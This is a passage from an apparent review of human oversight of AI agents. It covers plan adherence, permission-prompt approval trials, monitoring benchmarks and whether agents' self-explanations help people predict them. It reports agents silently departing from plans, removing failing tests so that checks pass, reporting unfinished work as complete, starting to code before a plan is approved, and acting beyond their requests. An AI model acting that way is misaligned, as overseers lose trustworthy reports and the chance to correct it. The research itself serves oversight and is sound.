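They built four versions. The first follows a fixed plan, and the second revises the remaining steps after each result. The third divides the task into subgoals and gives these to separate workers. The fourth, called Search, writes several plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a language model pick the best attempt.

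On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of tasks when the plan was only text in its context, and 92% with Search. Part of the gain came from extra attempts, since Search tried about three plans per task. But the ordinary agent completed only 53% when it had three attempts without a plan and the same kind of judge chose among them.

The fixed plan comes closest to an agent doing what it has declared, and it reached only 56%, so the full rise from 48% to 92% shouldn't be credited to carrying out declared plans. Revising the plan after each step brought success to 63%, and dividing the task into subgoals brought it to 84%. When DeepSeek-V4 chose among the four methods itself, it reached 72%. Search is also poorly suited to oversight, because an overseer who reads the candidate plans beforehand doesn't know which result the agent will keep. It also needs a fresh start for each attempt, which rules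 out tasks with irreversible steps.

An agent may not finish its plan even when a program enforces the order of the steps. With fixed plans on ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed the whole plan in 59% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, dividing the task into subgoals worked best, raising the share of bugs fixed from 36% to 44%. But in the run for which the researchers measured completion, the agent finished about 2 of its 14 declared steps on average, and the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks. The limit of 24 actions per task probably explains much of this low completion rate. An overseer could have relied on the agent not to test before it patched, but the agent might never have tested at all.

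A good result doesn't show that the agent followed its plan. A language model's ratings of the ALFWorld plans had almost no correlation with success (0.18 at most), so a well-written plan is also weak evidence of a good result.

### Stronger agents

The models in both studies are small or mid-sized by the standards of late 2026, so stronger agents may follow their plans more closely. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents plan and build browser games from scratch, in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. They divided each run into quarters, sampled actions from each quarter, and had a language model judge whether the actions followed the agent's original plan.

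On the largest games, GPT-6 Astra followed its plan in every sampled action that the reviewer could judge. Kimi K3 stayed at 100% for the first three quarters and fell to 98.6% in the last. GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 96% in the third quarter and 91% in the last, but nearly all its unplanned work still served the task. Typically, someone had approved additions after it wrote the plan.

Bai and colleagues measured what share of an agent's actions belonged to the plan, while Oota and colleagues, whose figures look far worse, measured whether all the planned steps took place. An agent that built half a game exactly as planned and then stopped could score 100% on the first measure and fail the second. The builds also used a workflow that assigned each planned task to a separate agent and checked the result before moving on, which may partly explain the better figures. The reviewers sampled only about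 8% of actions.

Few actions strayed from the task, and most of those that did were Kimi K3's. Many of them broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan. Bai and colleagues excluded such cases from one version of their score because the agent was still building the right game. An overseer should take them more seriously, because an agent that starts coding during the planning stage removes her chance to reject the plan.

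Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, checked whether agents left out parts of the plans they carried out. Sixteen developers each reviewed two plans, and the agents Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5) and Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) then carried out all 32 without help. The researchers traced 51 requests that the developers had added to the plans, such as a particular test or a rule about how to store data, and found that the agents fulfilled 42.

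In their ordinary planning modes, the agents fulfilled 11 of 18. Six of the seven failures concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small stages, which would have helped a developer find out whether the rest of the plan had worked. In one run, the agent stopped after changing the server, without making the planned web and mobile changes. It still passed every test of the required behaviour, so someone who looked only at those results would have thought the job complete.

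With Waypoint, the researchers' own planning tool, the agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests. Waypoint ends each phase of the plan with specific checks and tells the agent to record evidence for each. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the developers made different requests in the two conditions and it's unclear how much of the difference came from the checks. The agents took an average of 22 minutes to carry out these plans, instead of 15. Despite the checks, one agent used a method that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out.

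### Adaptation, replanning and silent departure

How much a departure from the plan should worry an overseer depends on what the agent does and whether she knows about it. If the developer's agent runs some existing tests that its plan left out, this is harmless adaptation, and knowing about it wouldn't change her decisions. In announced replanning, the agent might report that the new library needs a setting in the configuration file and revise its plan before editing the file. She then knows her old forecast is out of date and can make a new one. In a silent departure, the agent might take the two failing tests off the list and carry on as if the plan still held, which leaves her with a wrong forecast and no reason to change it.

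The formulas of Liu and colleagues don't distinguish these cases, because an announcement doesn't change the score and a useful extra action can lower it as much as a harmful one. The order check that Oota and colleagues used ignores extra actions, so the agent could remove the tests and still pass if it also completed the planned steps. In their second measure, a language model judges how much of the plan the agent completed. If the agent has explicitly revised its plan, the judge uses the new version, so announced replanning doesn't count against the agent.

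Bai and colleagues can separate adaptation from drift because they judge each action against both the original plan and the current task, including any approved changes. But an action that serves the task can still surprise the person in charge of it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use a judge that separately scores how far an agent went beyond the user's request and how serious the consequences were. Such a judge could distinguish an extra test run from a deleted database even if the plan mentioned neither.

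Overseers can't rely on agents to report departures from their plans. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports accounted for about 23% of the misalignment between developers and agents. Typically, the agent presented partial or unchecked work as finished. An agent may therefore depart from its plan without saying so, then report that it completed the plan.

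Users notice many departures from the expected course. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, found that 11.5% of reports described one, such as an agent not following a plan it had agreed with the user. Only 0.5% described an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. People may be more inclined to complain about a broken agreement than about an agent that is too rigid, so these figures don't show that agents adapt too readily. The reports also can't include departures that nobody noticed.

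### What would make a plan summary trustworthy

The surest way to make an agent follow its plan in order is to have a program enforce the order. This works well when someone can list the steps in advance, such as installing a library and running the tests. It works less well for finding out why two tests fail, because the agent may need to change its plan after each result. The overseer also needs to know where the agent stopped, because an agent that reaches its step limit may skip the final checks.

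Another approach leaves the agent free to change course but checks each action before it runs. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies a plan against written rules, then checks every proposed tool call, together with the calls before it, against the same rules. It blocks any call that would break a rule. For instance, a rule could forbid the agent to publish code it hasn't tested. The rules are an enforced limit because the system guarantees that the agent obeys them, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent follows the plan.

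Checking actions one at a time can also miss a change of plan. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to direct live traffic to whichever version of a program it has selected. In the safe case it has selected a reviewed version, but in the unsafe case it has replaced its goal along the way and selected an unreviewed one. The last action is the same in both cases, so a check on that action alone would allow it. The proposed system stops the unsafe run earlier by requiring authorisation for the change of goal. Presumably this works only if the agent has to submit its new goal to the system, since the system can't check a goal that the agent never states.

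Notifying the developer of changes to the plan would require less of the agent. The surrounding program could pause whenever a proposed action didn't match any step in the plan, and show her the action and the step it replaced. She would have little to read if the agent mostly kept to its plan, but the plan would have to be specific enough for the program to detect a mismatch. A step such as "Repair the code behind each failure" covers almost any edit, and an agent might well describe a change to the configuration file as a repair.

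Felder and colleagues recommend linking each commitment in a plan to a record of how the agent met it or departed from it, and keeping the agent's own account separate from any independent check. For the developer, one more line in the plan would be enough: "The list of tests will stay the same." A program outside the agent's control could then compare the list before and after every edit, and stop the agent as soon as a test disappeared.

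## What people catch when they review plans and single actions

A program can stop an agent from changing the list of tests if the developer has put a commitment not to change it in the plan. She will add that commitment only if she notices, while reading the plan, that nothing in it protects the list. If she misses this, she may get a second chance when the agent asks permission to run the command that edits the file.

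### Approving a command and approving a plan

When the developer approves a single command, she sees exactly what will run but not what will follow it. Sometimes she can't even tell what the command itself will do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives an example in a blog post about Claude Code. The instructions for a software package include a command for fetching some model files before the agent runs the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but the program that fetches the files also steals the user's data.

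A plan shows an overseer the purpose and order of the work, so she can reject an approach before the agent has spent an hour on it. But the agent writes its plan before it has seen any test results, so it can't list the commands it will run in response to them. The plan may also rest on a false premise that she can't spot. Before building their planning tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, one of whom described a plan that a network restriction made impossible. The agent had overlooked the restriction, which was buried in another team's wiki. Agents also often depart from their declared plans, so she can understand a plan perfectly and still wrongly predict what the agent will do.

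### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial of how well people review single commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

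The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed, so 137 were blocked by both and 110 by neither. Adding the testers to the automatic check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but so could differences between the testers, because each saw only one planted command. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they might have missed the command earlier too.

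The testers had less to lose than the developer does, because they weren't working on their own projects. They might have been more careful with real customers' invoices. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

The comparison with the automatic check needs more caution. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands its check blocked in the trial. A reviewer could also see from the text of the planted commands that they were dangerous. The developer's agent would do its damage with an ordinary edit to a configuration file, which is harmful only because of its effect on the invoices. Judging by the trial, the developer would probably miss that edit, but we don't know whether the check would catch it.

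Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is consistent with the trial, but users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

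The same article announced the switch to auto mode, so Anthropic was justifying a product change. Willison thinks the check works better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

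### Why a high rejection rate isn't proof of good review

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. Anthropic cites the difference as evidence that users examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but these figures don't show that reviewing plans is safer.

People reject plans for many reasons besides danger. The developer might want smaller steps, a different library or more tests. Suppose she misses a dangerous step in a plan but rejects the plan because she dislikes the names of the new files. Her rejection counts towards the 39%, even if the agent only changes the names and presents the plan again with the dangerous step still in it.

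A low rejection rate doesn't prove careless review either, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all commands. The experimenters planted dangerous commands, so we know that people miss some. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans behind the 39%, so we don't know how many of those people miss.

The rate also varies between tools. Felder and colleagues cite a system called HULA, in which engineers must approve a plan that lists the files to change. The engineers approved 82% of its plans.

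Of the ten practitioners that Felder and colleagues interviewed, six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Perhaps people reject a larger share of plans than of commands partly because they see fewer plans. If so, people might reject a smaller share of plans when a tool asks them to approve twenty small ones a day.

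### What experienced developers say they do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents, and identifies four forms of oversight. Developers set an agent's permissions and standing instructions before giving it a task (a priori control). They work out a plan with the agent (co-planning). They can monitor the agent as it runs, though these developers rarely did. They also review the result afterwards, which was the form of oversight they discussed most.

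Developers put real effort into co-planning. They asked the agent to justify its choices, divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves. They hoped this would leave them less to check at the end.

When reviewing the work, many of them then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judged the output partly by how good the plan looked. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent more when they didn't know the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as practical ways to cope with more material than anyone can read.

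If the agent in the running example removed the two failing tests from the list, relying on both the plan and the tests would not help, because the plan would still look sensible and the remaining tests would pass.

These interviews are good evidence that some skilled users have these habits, and of the reasons they give for them, but they can't show how common the habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, most of the tasks were small, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms partly reflects their questions. Some developers were also much stricter than others. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked.

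### Experiments on editing and approving plans

Experiments have found that involving people in an agent's work can fix some mistakes but introduce new ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) assigned 248 people to four groups. One group left the planning and the actions to the agent, one approved or corrected each action, one edited the plan, and one did both. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Its plans were flawed for the first three tasks and correct for the other three.

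| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
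| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The percentages measure how often the task ended correctly. On average, people who edited the plan and approved the actions did only slightly better than people who did neither, though they reported a heavier mental load.

In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges, but the agent's plan put both in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so the plan as written could produce only one exchange. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet between 80% and 89% of people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce the right result. Only about one in eight of those who could edit it ended up with both exchanges. The plan made sense as English, so to find the flaw, a reviewer had to know how the software would carry it out, much as the pilots had to know what would keep a programmed descent from starting.

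The plan for setting alarms was already good, and people who edited it made it worse on average and got worse results. For the trip to Japan, the plan was also fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have caught by reading the plan. People who approved each action had a chance to notice the mismatch, and their success rate rose from about 5% to over 20%.

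He and colleagues also found that involvement did not calibrate people's trust in the plans. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. This measure somewhat overstates misplaced trust, because it counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The plan for the credit card bill was flawed, but it led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so people who expected it to work were usually right. The currency task is better evidence that people trust plans that can't work.

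Of 717 cases in which the final plan received the top rating, 235 still ended with the wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5 did. Better models might not help people as much with the currency plan, because nothing in its text showed how the software would interpret it.

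Better tools can change what reviewers pay attention to. The 16 developers who tried Waypoint, the planning tool by Felder and colleagues, could attach comments to particular assumptions and decisions. They made 83 separate requests and remarks with it, compared with 54 in their agents' ordinary planning modes. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary modes, and added or corrected required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising the plan took them longer with Waypoint, an average of 18 minutes compared with 8.

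After using both tools, 15 of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone. But they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan, though the quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a real improvement. Nobody had planted faults in the plans, so we can't tell whether the developers would have caught more of them with Waypoint.

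An experiment with planted faults suggests that asking reviewers the right question can help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by an AI system. Three of the plans had a mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to say what the system must have assumed when it chose a particular step. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

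Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions brought no further benefit. Participants still found the question about a failed step more helpful. But they could see the consequences of the mistake in the finished draft, while the developer has to judge her agent's plan before there is any result.

Other studies focus more on how people use such tools than on what they catch. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface in which people plan with an agent, share its tasks and approve risky actions. In its user study, people used the interface for three tasks at once, and some said the approval requests would make it easier to leave the agent working while they did something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company thought aloud while using the same interface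 on tasks that sometimes caused errors. Neither study was a controlled test of whether joint planning helps people spot a bad plan.

### Finding the decisions an agent didn't mention

A reviewer can only question what she notices, and an agent may never mention the decision that matters most. A second AI system could read the whole record and point out that decision to her. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark of how well language models do this for software projects, with three parts of 100 cases each.

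In one part, the researchers removed several requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitoring model had to find important code behaviour that the documentation no longer covered. In another, they changed the code's behaviour in five ways that left every existing test passing. One such change could replace an exact comparison of answers with a looser one, which would change what a score means. The developer's problem is similar, because she too would see only passing tests.

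The last part uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The researchers cut each record off just before the objection, and the monitor had to identify the decision the user should check. In one example, an agent's clean-up routine risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

Eight models attempted all three parts. On the real sessions, their answers scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for matching the decision in question, where 1 is a perfect match. On the altered code, they scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for describing the changes correctly, even though they were told there were exactly five. The models also did worse on long records. On average, three of them cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third.

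Sun and colleagues then organised the records into groups of entries, each showing what the user had asked for, what the agent had done and what it had reported. In the developer's case, her request to get the tests passing would appear beside the removal of two tests and the closing report. Seven of the eight models did better on the real sessions with this arrangement, though the best score rose only to 0.52.

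Every case in the main test contained something to find. In a separate test, monitors often raised alarms on the half of cases that had nothing to find. With the organised records, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the real sessions that needed attention, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that needed attention and 16% of those that didn't. If one session in 20 contains a decision worth checking, then out of 1,000 sessions GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of the 50 that mattered and 152 of the other 950. About 15% of its alarms would be correct, and the developer might soon start to dismiss them.

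The real sessions may also make the task look easier than it is, because they include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. And the benchmark measures what models find, which may differ from what people do with the findings.

Sun and colleagues took a small step towards testing that by adding their method to Codex for five research tasks based on known problems. Codex mentioned the important issue in all five tasks with the added review, and in none without it. In one task, a check of a connection to an outside service had passed only because it reused a saved reply. In another, the instructions left out whether accuracy or recall mattered more, so Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. These examples show how a monitor can help, but we can't tell from five selected cases how often it would.

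### What a reviewable plan should contain

None of these experiments tested an ideal plan, but the mistakes people made suggest what one should include. The developer needs to know what effects to expect, which steps she can't undo, what the agent will do if something fails, and when it will stop to ask her.

Expected effects should be specific enough to check. A run that removed the failing tests would satisfy "Update the library and get the tests to pass" but not "All 212 tests still run and pass, and last month's invoices show the same dates as before." Waypoint's checks require this kind of detail. If a program can check a condition, the plan includes the command and the expected result. The agent isn't allowed to mark a condition as complete if only a person can judge it.

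The plan should mark which steps are irreversible. Some practitioners in the interviews accepted plans they hadn't fully understood because they could undo the work later, which is reasonable only if they know which steps they can't undo. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users often felt trapped once an agent had started in a poor direction, and recommends that they be able to edit the plan, pause the agent and return to an earlier state. The developer could let the agent edit files freely on a saved copy, then approve the exact command before it changes anything permanent. She would have fewer prompts to read, and more reason to read them because each would concern a permanent change. She would be wise to keep an automatic check as well, since even fresh reviewers missed most of the planted commands in Anthropic's trial.

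Fallbacks matter because an agent often surprises its overseer when its first attempt fails, as when Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site. A plan can cover the failures that the agent has reason to expect, though not every failure. The developer's plan could say, "If a test still fails after two repairs, leave it failing and report it." The agent should also list the assumptions behind its plan. In Waypoint, if the agent can't support an assumption with evidence from the code, it must include a later test or explain what happens if the assumption is false.

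The last item is a list of conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Felder and colleagues cite research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave unclear requests unresolved, so an overseer shouldn't assume that an agent will ask when it should. The developer could require the agent to ask before it changes any file that controls the tests. The program that runs the agent can enforce some conditions itself. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

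All this should fit on about one page. One of the interviewed practitioners never read more than that before accepting a plan, and the developer would probably miss a warning about her test list if it were on page six. Waypoint shows the assumptions, decisions and checks, and collapses the detailed instructions that only the agent needs.

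## Whether explanations help people predict an agent

A one-page plan can't cover everything an agent will run into, so the developer may also want to ask the agent why it did something. Suppose it has removed the two failing tests from the list and, when asked why, says that both checked a date format the new library no longer supports. If that is true, it also helps her predict what the agent will do on the next job, since an agent that removes only obsolete tests will leave the others alone. But if the explanation is plausible and wrong, she may be worse at predicting the agent than before she asked.

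### Measuring what an explanation adds

Researchers measure this benefit with a test of counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has seen a system respond to one input can predict its response to a changed one. The evaluator writes several changed versions of the input and runs the system on each to find out what it really does. The observer sees the original input and response and predicts the system's response to each changed version. She then reads the system's explanation of its original response and predicts again. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

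gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the evaluator prepares ten variations on the date library job. In one, the failing tests concern time zones. In another, five tests fail instead of two. The agent removes tests in four of the ten. Without an explanation, the developer predicts six of the ten correctly. After reading about the obsolete date format, she gets eight right, a gain of 20 percentage points. Some researchers also divide the gain by the most she could have gained:

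normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Here that is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, because the explanation halved her errors.

Suppose the agent had answered that it removes tests only as a last resort, when it is certain they no longer matter. This reassures the developer, so she predicts that it will leave the tests alone in all ten cases. She is right in six, the same as before, so the gain is zero. A colleague who knew the agent better and had predicted eight correctly would also drop to six if he believed the answer, for a gain of −20 points. The answer fits what the agent did, but it gives both of them the wrong idea of when the agent will remove tests again.

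An explanation can do well on this test without being faithful, meaning true to the process that produced the response. This is useful because there are good reasons to doubt that self-explanations, the accounts models give of their own behaviour, are faithful. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations, like its answers, can change from one run to the next, so judging either takes more than one run.

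### Trivia questions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on an unstated fact, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying the answer afterwards. Hong and Roth then used seven sets of altered questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely, and the researchers made the others by replacing a key word, changing a quantity such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption in the question.

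Explanations raised the accuracy of two language models acting as observers. The weaker one, GPT-3.5, improved by about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. The gain was similar whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

These gains are smaller than they look, because the observers could decline to guess and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. In one condition with an average-sized gain, the weaker observer's accuracy rose from 36% without an explanation to 66% with one. But the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 44% to 77%, and its accuracy on those questions rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have gone from about 64% to 77%, which is less than half the reported gain.

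In the study, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to 50 questions and their variations, and they had to guess every time. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as models, but they acknowledge that their sample was too small to learn much about small effects. People had also already seen the question when they made their second prediction, which may account for some of the improvement and confidence. The confidence is the more worrying result for an overseer. If an explanation makes the developer much surer that her agent will behave, but hardly any better at telling when it won't, she will let it continue in cases where she would otherwise have checked.

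The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a rule they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used that to predict the answer to a question about how many pupils were guaranteed lunch. Participants had more trouble when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed, which left them without a rule to apply. An explanation that gives several reasons can leave a similar doubt. In one of the study's questions, the model had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It mentioned their size and weight, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them. A reader can't tell from this explanation which reason mattered, so they can't predict whether the model would still say no if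 someone altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

An explanation can also contain a detail that seems relevant but isn't. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

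The explanations clearly helped the model observers in one way, by usually weakening their tendency to predict that the system would repeat its original answer, especially where that answer had been wrong. Explanations might also help an overseer who expects her agent to repeat its past behavior. But the model observers are doubtful stand-ins for her, because their predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match half the time.

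### Odd behaviour in open-ended use

Overseers mostly want explanations for behaviour that surprises them, and trivia questions are a poor source of such behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for it in responses to real users' prompts. They built an automated investigator that reads 30 responses to each prompt, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause.

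In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite those input names, the function adds the second number to a random number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which shows that the original names had caused the error.

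The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by 15 or less. An observer model read the conversation, with or without the original model's explanation of what it had done, and judged which claims were true.

The researchers gave five observers, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, explanations from a small and a large version of the model Qwen, but the explanations didn't improve the observers' predictions. They then trained both Qwen models on the investigator's findings so that their explanations would name causes and the experiments that supported them. The trained models' explanations improved the weakest observers' predictions but made the strongest observers' predictions worse.

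Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific statements that were often wrong. The training material may have encouraged such statements because it consisted of reports with experiments and measured rates, so the models learned to write similar reports about new cases without running any experiments. Believing such a report does little harm to a weak observer but more to a strong one, like the well-informed colleague in the earlier example, who gives up a better prediction.

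Mayne, Kang and colleagues had reached a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Explanations from every model tested made observers more accurate at predicting that model's behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This reduced the observers' errors by 11% to 36.5% (the normalised gain). Very weak models gave weak explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not reliably better. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the models in Mayne and Kang's study classified records laid out as tables, whereas their own cases were mistakes and oddities in free-form conversations.

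### Why the results differ

When the input is a table, an explanation can identify the two or three columns that determined the decision, and the observer can look up those columns in the next record. In a long conversation, however, any phrase might have caused the behaviour, and the explanation may well be about a different phrase from the one the evaluator changes.

How much an observer can gain from an explanation also depends on how well it could already guess. When Hong and Roth added background facts to a question, the stronger observer predicted the answer correctly 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one, so the stronger observer had less to learn. Their human participants were already right about 82% of the questions with a changed quantity, and explanations raised that to only 84%. On questions that reversed an assumption, people were right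 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than random guessing.

An observer can even gain a good deal from an explanation without learning anything about the system. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared six kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted how each would answer a different question about the same passage. The models produced some of the explanations themselves. For the others, a separate method removed or altered pieces of the passage and reported which ones had influenced the answer.

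| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points, lowest to highest of three models) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
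| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Plain templates that quoted the key sentence did far better than a polished version. The step-by-step reasoning did best, but Hong and Roth found that one model's reasoning also helped the observer predict other models. Reasoning from Llama-3 raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama-3 itself and by an average of 18 points for the other two models.

About three quarters of that gain therefore came from information about the passage. For example, one passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, and the changed question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The observer first predicted the answer "1890". With the reasoning, which pointed out that the passage didn't mention an Eastern office, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Any careful reader would decline, so the reasoning helped the observer more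 by clarifying the question than by revealing something about Llama-3.

The developer could be misled in the same way. If her agent explains how the new library handles leap years, she will predict the agent's next few edits better because she now understands the library. But understanding the library won't help her predict what the agent does when it can't fix a test.

Overseers should probably give more weight to the negative result from Karvonen and colleagues than to the positive ones. The developer can predict most routine steps without help. She needs an explanation when the agent has done something strange, and the investigator selected those cases. This evidence also has limits, because the observers were models and most of the conversations involved a single response instead of a long series of actions.

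### Predicting an agent's next action

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested people on sequences of actions by agents moving around a simple grid of rooms after a disaster. An engineer could clear rubble, and a medic could treat the victims underneath. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, some explored every room first, and others followed a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims.

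The researchers, not the agents, produced the explanations. They fitted a decision tree, a branching set of simple tests, to the actions they had observed. To explain an action, they had a language model put the branch that led to it into plain English. If every test on that branch checked whether a room was unexplored, the explanation could be that the agent was exploring and would pass by the rubble.

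Each of the 29 participants watched part of a run without knowing which strategy the agent was following. They predicted its next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. Some explanations were based on the tree, some were the bare text of the branch, some were written by a language model from examples of the agent's past actions, and some were written by a human expert.

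The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) under two conditions. With the tree-based explanation, the odds were 4.0 times those with no explanation, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% of the time. The difference between these explanations and the expert's was not statistically significant.

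The odds of a correct prediction with the tree-based explanation were 14.2 times those with explanations written from past actions, and 18.1 times those with the bare branch. Both ratios are much larger than the 4.0 for the comparison with no explanation, which implies, surprisingly, that people did worse with these explanations than with none. Dividing 14.2 by 4.0 suggests roughly that someone who was right half the time without an explanation would have been right only about 22% of the time after reading one written from past actions.

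When participants compared explanations side by side, they showed no significant preference for the tree-based ones over those written from past actions. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they liked it as much as the other one or more because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also couldn't reliably detect false statements, as the passages they marked as false had no significant relationship to the ones that were false.

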